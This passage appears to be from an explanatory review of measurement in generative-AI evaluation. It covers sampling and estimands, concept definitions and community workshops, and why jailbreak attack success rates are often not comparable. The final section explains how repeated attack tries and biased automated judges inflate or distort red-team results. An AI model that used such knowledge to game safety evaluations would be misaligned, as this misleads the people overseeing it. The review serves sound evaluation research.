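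The figure of 3.2% is right for some purposes. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a survey of how visible sources are in AI-generated answers, distinguishes two cases. If researchers define an outside population in advance, a different sample changes the estimate but not the estimand. If they define the population as their own weighted panel of queries, changing the weights changes the estimand. If a team decided that it cared about an equal mix of ordinary and group-related queries, 3.2% would be the right answer, but the team couldn't describe it as the rate that users encounter.

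### A half-and-half sample in practice

An error close to the invented one occurred in research on threats of violence. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, examined a pool of 2,000 sentences in five languages that researchers had used to test the Grievance Dictionary, a weighted word list for detecting grievance and related warning signs. Half the sentences had high dictionary scores. The other half was labelled "random" but was a selection of low-scoring sentences, all of which scored below 0.05 and 985 of which, out of 1,000, scored exactly zero.

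A score for the whole pool therefore described a mixture that existed only in the study. Tian and Rizoiu write that such a score "estimates no well-defined quantity". They drew a new random sample of 1,500 sentences before running the dictionary, and found at least one of the warning signs in 12.9% of them. In the old pool, annotators had found at least one sign in 34% of sentences (685 of 2,000).

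The old figures almost rule out sampling as the explanation for the whole drop. Annotators had marked 46% of the high-scoring half and 23% of the low-scoring half, and no weighted average of those rates can be as low as 12.9%. Sentences with middling scores were in neither half, but it would be odd if they had the lowest rate of all. Annotation had also changed. The old annotators saw each sentence alone, while the new benchmark supplied the full post. The two figures probably differ in the concept and instances columns as well as the population column, and dividing the drop among the three would take further work.

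### Trading bias against variance

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that once evaluators have named a target parameter, they can use established statistical methods to correct for an unrepresentative sample, calculate interval estimates, test hypotheses, and balance bias against variance. Balancing bias against variance matters because an unbiased estimator isn't always the best one.

Suppose the ChatSearch team can afford to have experts label 1,000 randomly chosen responses, or can use a classifier to label 100,000. The experts' labels are perfect, but with a prevalence of 0.68% the standard error is about 0.26 percentage points. The classifier overstates the prevalence by 0.10 points on average, but its standard error is only about 0.03 points. The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error, the squared bias plus the variance. Its square root is about 0.26 points for the experts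 and 0.10 points for the classifier, so the classifier does better despite its bias. If it overstated the prevalence by 0.50 points, the experts would do better.

In practice the team wouldn't know the classifier's bias unless it checked some of the labels. The bias might also differ between two versions of ChatSearch, which would distort a comparison between them. A sensible compromise is to label a smaller random sample by hand and use it to correct the classifier's total.

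### Sending findings back

Like the four-level scheme, the grid has backward arrows for revisions, but some of the grid's arrows cross columns. For example, if the measurements vary too much, the team might change the sampling design or the annotation procedures.

In the invented ChatSearch sample, about 96% of the variance in the weighted estimate comes from the ordinary queries, because they carry 95% of the weight and the team labelled only 2,000 of them. The half-and-half design made the estimate of overall prevalence slightly less precise than a simple random sample of 4,000, which would have given an interval of about 0.43% to 0.93%. The best split of 4,000 labels would be roughly 3,340 ordinary responses and 660 others, for an interval of about 0.46% to 0.90%.

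The equal split is better for estimating a different quantity, the rate among queries that mention a social group. With 2,000 responses to such queries, the interval around 6% is about one percentage point either way. A simple random sample would contain only about 200 of them, which would widen the interval to more than three points either way. The team needs to decide which of these quantities it most wants to know before it can choose a good sampling design.

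A team can split the sample differently or give annotators clearer instructions and still be estimating the same quantity. If it redefines stereotyping or removes some users from the population, the estimand changes, and the old and new estimates are no longer directly comparable. A company that dislikes its result could keep revising until it finds a population with a lower rate. Chouldechova and colleagues don't set rules against this, but a dated record of the grid would at least let an outsider see which cell had changed.

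### A maths exam in the same form

Chouldechova and colleagues claim that their form describes very different evaluations in the same terms. Their contrasting example is an evaluation of mathematical reasoning in a tutoring system built on a language model. The evaluators measure the system's average performance on questions from the maths section of the CSAT, South Korea's university entrance exam. The details in this grid are again invented.

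| | Amount | Concept | Instances | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Average | Performance in mathematics | Test questions | The Korean exam |
| Systematized | The expected share of questions answered correctly | A final answer equal to the official one | A question and the system's first answer, without outside tools | Every question that the examiners might set |
| Operationalized | The proportion correct | A program that compares answers with the official key | A fixed prompt and fixed settings | The 30 questions on the latest paper |
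| Applied | 90% | Right or wrong for each answer | 30 stored answers | The same 30 questions |

The mathematics turns out to be the same as for ChatSearch. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) defines a model's accuracy as

*γ = E[L(M(X))]*

where *X* is a question drawn from some distribution of questions, *M(X)* is the model's answer, *L* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *E* means the average over that distribution. Like the prevalence of stereotyping, this is an average of ones and zeros over a population. The same formulas for bias, variance and intervals therefore apply to both.

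The exam's population depends on whether an evaluator cares only about these 30 questions or about all the questions that might have appeared. In *New Report* (February 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Suppose the system answers 27 of the 30 correctly and would always give the same answers. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, with no sampling error. If the 30 questions are a random sample from a wider universe, a standard method for small samples gives an interval of roughly 74% to 97% for its generalized accuracy. NIST warns that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a ranking of models and a claim about their ability may need different error bars.

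Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because test questions often come in clusters. If each of several sources contributes *m* questions, and results within a source have a correlation of *ρ*, the textbook formula multiplies the variance by

*deff = 1 + (m − 1)ρ*

where *deff* is short for design effect. Take 400 programming tasks, 40 from each of 10 software projects, with *ρ* = 0.1. The design effect is 4.9, so the interval should be about 2.2 times as wide as the simple formula suggests, and the 400 tasks carry about as much information as 82 unrelated ones. The ChatSearch team would face the same problem if a few users had sent most of the sampled queries.

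*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tests this correction on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs from 12 code repositories. When success meant solving a problem on the first attempt, widening the ordinary intervals by the square root of the estimated design effect made them contain the true value about as often as they should. The correction worked less well when success meant solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, and in one arrangement of the maths problems the intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. The correlation also depended on both the model and the benchmark, so an evaluator can't simply use one model's figure to plan a test of another.

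An evaluator can use the two grids to compare the designs of the two tests, even though their scores, 90% in mathematics and 0.68% stereotyping, cannot be meaningfully compared. The tests differ in what supports their intervals. The ChatSearch team draws at random from a list of real queries. Nobody has a list of every question that the Korean examiners might set, so the maths interval depends on the assumptions that the latest paper resembles a random draw and that the system had not seen it in training.

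The form also helps readers compare tests that look alike. The invented example shows that the same system could have a stereotyping rate of 3.2% or 0.68%, depending on the population. If one company reported the first rate for its search engine and another reported the second, readers would prefer the second product. They could see from the population column that the two rates covered different populations, provided that both companies had filled it in honestly.

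The maths example also shows how the form can conceal a problem. Chouldechova and colleagues begin with the system's mathematical reasoning, which is a construct, but the concept in their sentence is "performance", which is a criterion. An evaluator could fill in every cell correctly for performance and then report a result about reasoning, and the grid would not reveal the substitution. To catch it, the evaluator would have to put "mathematical reasoning" in the concept column and defend a definition of it. A final answer that matches the key would then look like rather weak evidence of reasoning.

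### What the framework leaves open

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal doesn't help anyone decide which task to set. In the invented example, the ChatSearch team asked about the prevalence of stereotyping and found a rate of only 0.68%. But the 5% of queries that mention social groups produce about 44% of all the stereotyping, and a person who asks such questions gets a stereotyping response 6% of the time. A team that started from those users' experience would have chosen a different population and reported a number almost nine times as high, with equally good statistics.

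The columns also don't cover how to interpret a result or what to decide from it. If ChatSearch gave 10 million responses a day, a prevalence of 0.68% would mean 68,000 daily responses with stereotypes. Whether that should delay a release depends on how harmful the responses are, what the alternatives are and who bears the consequences, none of which are in the columns.

When the framework appeared, there was also little evidence that it improves evaluations. Its creators refined it on examples that included speech recognition, face verification and topic modelling (sorting documents by theme), but the paper works through only the hypothetical ChatSearch. They didn't test whether teams that use the grid make fewer mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) later applied the same ideas to a more demanding task in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, which examines published safety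 tests. The framework can also be hard for outside researchers to apply, because they seldom have a company's logs and so often can't sample typical use, however carefully they define it.

Finally, Chouldechova and colleagues say what evaluators should do but not how to do it. They note that a complex sampling design or a full definition of a complex concept might need several pages, while the grid has room for a phrase. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* is an attempt to supply some of the missing detail for one concept, unfairness. Under its proposal, evaluators would specify the harm or benefit at stake, the characteristics that should not affect who receives it, and the characteristics that can justify different treatment. Evaluators need less help with the population column, because statistics textbooks have explained for decades how to draw and weight a sample.

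## Writing the definition: AI assistance and affected communities

No textbook offers comparable help with the concept column. Evaluators probably skip systematization, Wallach and colleagues' term for writing an explicit definition, more often than any other step, because it is slow and difficult. In 2026, researchers tried to make it more practical, either by having a language model draft the definition or by writing it with the people it concerns.

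### Starting from the data

An interview study shows what people do when nobody writes a definition first. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, researchers asked 15 data scientists in education and healthcare how they had chosen target variables, the quantities that their models learn to predict. In the textbook order, a researcher defines mathematical proficiency, designs a test of it and then collects scores. The interviewees usually had to start with data that someone had collected for another purpose, and look for a variable that could stand in for the construct. ("Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand.)

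One interviewee wanted to predict the complications of diabetes, and first defined these as heart disease. Heart disease was hard to predict from the available data, so the interviewee switched to kidney function. But the data included kidney markers closely related to the new outcome, so it was unclear whether the model had found anything of interest. In effect, "complications" came to mean whatever the model could predict. The interviewee accepted this because the project only had to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

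Several interviewees had firm cut-offs for accuracy. One required an AUC of 0.7 before going ahead with a project. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) But they often relaxed their standards for validity to keep a model simple or cheap. The researchers attribute this difference to accuracy being a single number, whereas validity requires several kinds of evidence.

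The researchers suggest that a team set a minimum standard for validity, simplicity and other criteria before it starts, so that it can't quietly lower the standard later. But a minimum for validity means little without at least a rough definition to judge against. The researchers don't conclude that data scientists should always finish the definition before working with the data. Some good definitions came from working through examples: one interviewee and a vet spent 20 to 30 rounds correcting a rule for identifying diseases in animals' records. Evaluators of generative AI are less tied to old data, because they can usually produce new outputs to score. They are more likely to be short of time and expert attention, which a language model might save.

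### Having a model draft it

Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, began by giving definitions a fixed form, which they call a concept spec. A spec consists of patterns, and each pattern is a sentence with slots in it. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric is:

*The text references TARGET GROUP and conveys HATE EXPRESSION toward that group.*

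Each slot has a list of possible values, with definitions. Here the nine target groups include groups defined by religion, disability and age, and the four expressions are slurs, negative stereotypes, dehumanisation and demonisation. One sentence therefore covers 36 combinations, and annotators only need to mark which values apply. Each pattern also comes with definitions of its key terms and the theories behind it, so readers can see why the pattern is included.

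The researchers had OpenAI's o3, now an old model, write specs in two ways. The simpler way used a single prompt that explained systematization, set out the format and listed the qualities of a good spec. The other gave copies of the model (agents) different roles, in imitation of a careful team. One agent reviewed the literature. Others played a panel of experts, which for hate-based rhetoric had 11 members, including a human-rights lawyer, a content moderator and a trauma psychologist. The panel proposed ways hate can appear, a moderator agent merged the proposals, and after several rounds two more agents wrote and criticized drafts. For hate-based rhetoric, the agents' spec had seven patterns, including one for coded language, while the single prompt produced three.

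The researchers' other concept was digital empathy, roughly how empathetic a chatbot's replies are. For comparison, they converted a published definition of each concept to the same format by hand. Two experts then scored the specs from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), each spending about 15 hours on the three versions for one concept.

| Quality | Hate: one prompt | Hate: multi-agent | Hate: published | Empathy: one prompt | Empathy: multi-agent | Empathy: published |
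|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of turning it into an instrument | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Granularity (how fine the distinctions are) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Provenance (whether decisions are traceable) | – | 3 | 4 | – | 2 | 5 |
| Completeness | – | 4 | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |
| Salience (relevance to stakeholders) | – | 4 | 2 | – | 4 | 4 |

The single prompt left no record of how o3 reached its definition, so the experts could not score the definition on the last three rows.

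On the first three rows, o3's specs mostly matched or beat the published definitions. This is weak evidence that o3's specs are better, because the scholars who wrote the published definitions were not writing for this format, whereas o3 was given the list of desired qualities. Both experts are also co-authors of the paper, though they took no part in generating the specs. And with only one expert per concept, nobody can tell how much a score reflects the quality of the spec and how much it reflects the strictness of the expert.

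The low scores are more informative than the comparison. Three of o3's four specs got a 1 for clarity, which means the expert found multiple unresolved faults in the definitions. The main fault was internal inconsistency. In the multi-agent spec for hate-based rhetoric, the definition of a protected characteristic includes language, but the list of target groups has no entry for speakers of a particular language. Migration status is in the list but not in the definition. An annotator who saw an insult to speakers of some language would have to choose between the definition and the list.

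In the work on empathy, one definition of emotional support had a different fault. It searched for phrases such as "here for you" and "understand". A computer could apply this rule perfectly consistently, but it would count "I don't understand the question" as emotional support.

A human editor could fix such mistakes, and Agarwal and colleagues present the specs as drafts for people to revise. But one of the agents was meant to check drafts against the same worksheet that the experts used, and both multi-agent specs still got a 1 for clarity. A newer model may well do better. The multi-agent method also makes the reasoning open to inspection by recording the panel's discussions, but few teams would have time to inspect it. Each record was over a hundred pages long, and the experts found it infeasible to examine one thoroughly.

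### How much two definitions share

Two specs can have different slots and still make the same distinctions. One might list "veiled threat" where another combines a hostile tone with an implicit style. To find out how much the specs had in common, the researchers had GPT-5.4 annotate the same texts with each of them: 2,000 posts from the social network Gab for hate-based rhetoric, and 764 chatbot replies for empathy. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict each label in one spec (the target) from all the labels in another (the source). For a target label *g*, the score, which they call information recoverability, is

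*R_g = 1 − CE_g / H_g*

Here *H_g* is the entropy of the label, which is how uncertain someone would be about it if they knew only how common it was. *CE_g* is the cross-entropy, which measures how far off the model's predictions are. If a label applies to half the posts, its entropy is 1 bit, so predictions with a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits give a score of 0.4. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the source labels are no help. For the overall figure, the researchers add up the cross-entropies and the entropies separately before dividing, so labels with more uncertainty count for more.

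The overall scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.51. The highest was for predicting the one-prompt hate spec from the multi-agent one. The reverse scored only 0.39, which suggests that the one-prompt spec is coarser. If one spec separates reclaimed slurs from hostile ones and another puts both under "profanity", the finer labels predict the coarser ones but not vice versa. All the scores below 0.2 came from comparisons with the published definition of empathy, which rates replies on scales, while o3's specs sort them into types.

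A low score means that two specs divide up a concept differently, and either could be good. Noise in the labels probably also lowers the scores. When a second model repeated the annotation, its agreement with GPT-5.4 was moderate for hate-based rhetoric (0.59 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and lower for empathy (0.40 to 0.48). Noisy labels are hard to predict, so even a spec compared with itself would score below 1 if different models did the labelling. Comparing each spec with itself in this way would give a ceiling for the other scores.

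Even so, none of o3's hate specs scored above 0.43 against the published definition. Two teams could measure "hate-based rhetoric" in the same posts, one using an o3 spec and the other the published definition, and report quite different breakdowns of it. Their totals might still be similar, since the score concerns the finer distinctions.

### Asking the people concerned

The multi-agent specs scored 4 out of 5 for salience on both concepts. The worksheet calls for evidence of salience in the form of stakeholder involvement, but the only stakeholders involved were simulated. Agarwal and colleagues say that a simulated discussion is no substitute for real experts or affected communities.

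For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, researchers held hour-long online workshops to define when an AI-generated picture of a culturally important object is appropriate. The 27 participants were ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. The UK participants discussed guide canes and braille notetakers, which are electronic devices for reading and writing braille, and listened to descriptions of the images. The Indian groups discussed a board game, a drum, a saree and a racing boat.

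Participants said whether each image could represent the object to the general public, and why. They then named the features that mattered most, and the researchers turned these into a rubric of yes-or-no requirements for each object. A guide cane, for example, must be shaped like a long stick, have white sections and a tip, and not look like a wooden walking stick or a candy cane. An image counts as appropriate only if it meets every requirement.

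Much of what participants contributed came from using the objects, as when they imagined holding the cane in the picture or reading the braille by touch. When the researchers had GPT-4o write rubrics for the same objects, its rubric for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind reader. Its rubric for the saree was much closer to the participants'. A model's draft may therefore be good enough for some objects, but a team can only find out which by asking someone who knows the objects.

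Some choices were about preference more than knowledge. Braille notetakers come with either a standard keyboard or a braille one, and participants consistently preferred to see the braille keyboard, because it emphasises tactile culture. A model that knew everything about notetakers still couldn't make that choice for them. (The final rubric accepts both keyboards, so the preference has no effect on the score.)

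The researchers left out requirements on which participants were sharply divided, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. They acknowledge that this risks reproducing the dominant view within a community. Participants gave conflicting verdicts on 33% of the workshop images. When a researcher applied the rubrics by hand, the result matched the majority verdict on over 80% of those images. But the researchers had used the same verdicts to write the rubrics, so the match mainly shows that they summarized the discussions fairly.

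They also tested whether GPT-4o could apply the finished rubrics to 300 new images, 50 of each object. It agreed with the researcher who had run the relevant workshops on 78% to 88% of images, depending on the object. This agreement is less impressive because most of the images were bad. For every object except the guide cane, the researcher approved 18% of images or fewer, and rejecting every image would have matched the researcher's judgments at least as often as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o was also too lenient on most objects. It approved 20% of the braille notetakers, compared with the researcher's 8%, and 17% of the boats, none of which the researcher approved.

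GPT-4o and the researcher agreed 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether braille dots formed valid cells. The braille errors are a fault in the measuring instrument, GPT-4o, and a better judge could correct them. Another requirement was that the game board be made of teak, but it may be impossible for anyone to tell that from a photograph. In that case, the definition may need to change.

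### Revising an existing definition

Workshops can also improve a definition experts have already written. In New York, Nguyen and colleagues tested Corvi and colleagues' definition of erasure by starting with participants' own experiences and showing them the published definition only near the end. The order mattered because people who saw the definition tended to say it looked reasonable. Six of the definition's 12 patterns never came up in participants' own examples, though participants accepted these patterns after reading them. That acceptance is weaker evidence for the patterns than unprompted examples would have been.

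The borderline cases were more useful. Participants thought limiting an event to women was exclusionary but not erasure. They saw erasure in a version that told trans women to make their own spaces, because it implied that trans women are not women. An evaluator could put both examples straight into the annotators' guidelines.

Other comments concerned patterns across many responses. Participants considered a chatbot that writes about a heterosexual couple whenever someone asks for a love story. No single story erases anybody, but one participant said that a hundred of them in a row would. Annotators who read one output at a time would find nothing to mark, so the evaluators would have to change the instances column in the previous section's grid from a single response to a set of responses.

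Nguyen and colleagues made the final decisions about the definition. They propose adding the failure to credit a group's cultural contributions, which several participants raised. Some participants also wanted to include dismissive labels such as "conspiracy theorist" and "MAGA". The researchers left this question open because such labels can refer to political positions rather than marginalized groups. That distinction is defensible, but their participants leaned liberal, and a more conservative group might have drawn it differently.

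### Whether the numbers improve

None of these studies tested whether a better definition leads to better measurements. Agarwal and colleagues didn't examine whether specs improve annotation or whether practitioners find them less work. Nguyen and colleagues stopped before building an instrument. The researchers who ran the workshops on cultural objects did build one, but they compared their rubrics with GPT-4o's only by reading them, not by scoring the same images with both.

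A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Three groups of annotators could score the same outputs, one with only the name of the concept, one with a model's draft definition, and one with a draft that affected people had revised. Researchers could then compare the scores with the judgments of community members who had no part in the revision, and record how many hours each definition took to write. Agreement among annotators would not be enough to show success, because the phrase-search measure of emotional support would produce almost perfect agreement.

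If the model's draft did as well as the revised one, teams could reserve workshops for subjects that models handle poorly, such as braille notetakers. If neither draft did better than the concept's name alone, the main reason to systematize would be to let outsiders see and dispute what evaluators have chosen to count. That would still be useful, but it might not persuade a busy team to do the extra work.

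## When can attack success rates be compared?

Even teams that agree on a definition can produce numbers that shouldn't be compared, and safety testing has many examples. Developers and academics often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as having drawn undesirable output from a system. They use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another or that one attack method works better. Chouldechova and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (January 2026) that the rates often don't support such claims. An earlier workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), went further and advised against comparing the rates in most cases. The later paper sets out two conditions under which a comparison is sound.

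Both conditions come from an analogy with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment keeps people alive longer is making a claim about future patients. The claim compares two estimands, the survival rates of future patients on each treatment, and the trial's 65% and 40% are estimates of them. Calling the new treatment "better" requires a further judgment, because it might have terrible side effects.

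Now suppose the researchers compare two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. If the treatments are equally good, and 80% of patients alive at the start of each year survive it, the new treatment will appear better, with 64% survival against 51%. The first condition, conceptual coherence, rules out such comparisons because it requires estimands that can be meaningfully compared. The second, measurement validity, requires the reported rates to track those estimands. A trial would fail the second condition if one hospital routinely lost contact with the families of patients who died.

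A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety ranking of models, accounts for this by also testing whether models answer harmless requests.

### Many tries against one

To define the quantity that an attack success rate estimates, evaluators have to specify what counts as success, what attackers might ask for, and the conditions attackers work under. Chouldechova and colleagues call this specification a probabilistic threat model. Evaluators also need a rule for combining several tries at the same request. Researchers use different rules but call all the results attack success rates.

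In one published study, method A had a success rate of 0.89 and method B had 0.31 on the same model, and the researchers concluded that method A was more effective. For method A, they collected 392 responses to each request, used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, and checked whether it succeeded. For method B, they collected one response. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 tries works, while the 0.31 is the share for which a single try works.

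If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

*1 − (1 − p)ᴷ*

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. A method that works one time in a hundred would therefore score 1% under the rule for method B and 98% under the rule for method A, so we can't tell from the published figures which method is more effective. The researchers could have run a fairer test by scoring 392 of the 500 candidate attempts that method B generated for each request on the way to its final one.

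Chouldechova and colleagues seem slightly too strict in treating comparable estimands as a necessary condition. Three-year survival can't exceed two-year survival on the same treatment, so if the new treatment's three-year rate beat the standard treatment's two-year rate, it would also beat the standard treatment's three-year rate. Similarly, if method B had won with one try against 392, that would have been good evidence for method B. In the published comparison, the method with 392 tries won, so this reasoning doesn't support the result.

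Extra tries can account for much of a method's apparent success. Another study gave each of 17 methods about 50 tries per request but sent the unaltered requests only once as a baseline. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request to one of the same models 50 times, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. On that model, the best of the 17 methods had a published success rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who reports a best-of-many rate for a new method should show that it beats repeating the unaltered requests.

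The number of tries can also change which method ranks first. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested several ways of getting models to comply with requests they would normally refuse. On one model, one method led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings, but trailed it by 50 points when the researchers limited both to five responses per request. They also changed how the first method organised its tries, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.

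A reader can't convert a single-try attack success rate into a best-of-49 rate without knowing how success varies between requests. Suppose an attack always succeeds on 20 requests out of 100 and never succeeds on the rest. Its success rate is 20% with one try and 20% with 49. If every request instead had a 20% chance of success on each try, the single-try rate would still be 20%, but the best-of-49 rate would be almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in their experiments. In most configurations of one model, the single-try rate stayed near 20%, but the best-of-49 rate rose sharply in those where small chances of success were spread over more requests.

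Some developers now publish success rates both per attempt and per scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. Without an extra safeguard Anthropic adds in its products, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and 31 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at each would almost certainly have broken all 40, so the model must have been much weaker in some scenarios than in others. Claude Opus 5 looks far safer than Fable 5.1 by attempts (2.68% succeeded) but only a little safer by scenarios (27 of 40 had at least one success).

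The share of attempts that succeed is more relevant for an attacker who gets one chance, and the share of scenarios for one who can keep trying. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely, so allowing 200 may give the attacker more tries than is realistic. In a different test, the success rate Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1 rose from 0.1% with one attempt to 1.0% with 15. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, makes clear which count it uses on two of its benchmarks by labelling the result "Chance of a break within one attempt".

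### Which requests, and which system

Conceptual coherence also depends on the requests. Researchers sometimes conclude that a model is more vulnerable to one type of harm than another because attacks of that type succeed more often. If nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests, the difference may only mean that one set was easier. Even without matching, the comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from real use, because the rates would then describe how often each kind of failure happens there.

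Tests built from past attacks have a related problem, because a model that the attackers targeted tends to do worse than one they had never seen. The attacks in Anthropic's second test came from public competitions, so Anthropic left the models targeted there out of its comparison. Even so, the other companies' models may have had additional safeguards switched on, and in 23% of the runs for Fable 5.1 a safety filter passed the request to an older Claude model, which answered instead. The 0.1% fairly describes what users of the product would encounter, but it doesn't measure the new model alone.

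### Harmless requests in a test of harm

Even when two estimands are comparable, the attack success rates can be poor estimates of them, in part because of the requests used in the test. The study of 17 methods used 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories that AI companies' policies restrict. Even without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests, and with 80% or more in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were acceptable.

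Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the requests asked whether a model could do something forbidden, without giving it enough detail to do it. The original study had highlighted this category as having the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%, despite OpenAI's ban.

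In the example outputs that accompanied the study, Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation. A model that refused only that request would have a 90% attack success rate without ever clearly breaking the policy. This is a failure of face and content validity, as defined in the first section. The sample is only ten requests, and other readers might classify some of the borderline ones differently, but moderate disagreement wouldn't be enough to support the published conclusion.

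### Errors by the judge

The other main source of error is the judge. Let *a* be the true attack success rate. The judge's true positive rate (*TPR*) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (*FPR*) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one try per request, the expected value of the reported rate is

*TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)*

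Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can appear different. The table gives their example, with the error rates that their figures imply.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's true positive rate | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Judge's false positive rate | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected reported rate | 0.60 | 0.46 |

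The formula gives 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for system 1 and 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for system 2. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal a problem. With 1,000 requests per system, the 14-point gap would be more than six times its standard error and highly significant on an ordinary test.

Published results suggest that this is a practical problem. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a judge based on simple rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the order reversed, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The judges in that study also often misclassified the distinctive safe responses of an older model, Claude 2.1, as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

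Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger disagreement. A judge that counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success gave one method a rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight they tested. A language model that assessed how specific and convincing the responses were gave the same method 2.7%, the lowest. Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, so the researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request.

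Language models can give different verdicts when their instructions are reworded, so they aren't automatically better judges. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge 12 versions of its instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the six models in the study, most of the variation came from rewording that kept the structure and framing the same.

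*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels for 6,642 responses. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' accuracy was often close to chance (50%), and it varied with both the model and the method of attack. In one case, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false positives. The sample probably understates judges' accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out obvious refusals that are presumably easy to recognise. However, the false positives in the sample are the errors that inflate a success rate, because each one is counted as a successful attack.

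False positives also accumulate when a method gets many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, a system that never misbehaves will have a best-of-392 rate of 98%, by the same calculation as for method A. Real mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since a judge that wrongly flags one response to a request may wrongly flag similar ones, but false positives can only raise the measured rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends counting a request as a success only after collecting several flagged responses to it.

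### Correcting the rates

If evaluators know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate from the reported rate *r*:

*a = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)*

For the two systems in the table, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50, so the false difference disappears. Estimating the error rates is expensive because people have to label a sample of responses from each system. Labeling responses from only one system and using the same correction for both would cost less, but it can widen the false difference. With system 1's error rates, system 2's corrected rate would be (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 0.27. The apparent gap would grow from 14 points to 23, although the true gap is zero.

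Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an example of this in real data. Using a shared correction to compare two models' answers to exam questions produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. The danger is greatest when the judge is only slightly better than chance, because *TPR* − *FPR* is then close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler advises checking the judge on each model separately before sharing a correction.

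Even a few false positives can badly distort a very low rate, as with the rare stereotypes in the ChatSearch example. When a test produces few successes, the simplest remedy is for a person to read them all. Anthropic's 0.1% seems to come from five successes in 7,124 runs, which would be quick to check. Successes that the judge missed would be much harder to find.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators define success and the threat model before testing, and choose estimands whose comparison would support the claim they want to make. Evaluators should also check that complying with each request would count as a failure. Finally, they should report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method, and correct the attack success rates if those errors differ much.

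Using the same procedure for every system is not enough to satisfy these recommendations, as the table shows, where both systems had the same judge. The procedure also doesn't always have to be the same. A team that measures toxic speech in Canada needs different instruments for English and French, but it can compare the results if both instruments fit the same definition of toxic speech.

Following the advice about judges in full would take a lot of human labelling. A study of 17 methods and eight models has 136 combinations, so even 100 labels for each would mean 13,600 labels. Keeping every response is an easier first step. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. They chose their examples from well-known papers and did not survey the field, so the examples show that these mistakes occur in influential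 work but not how common they are.

### Red teaming without a rate

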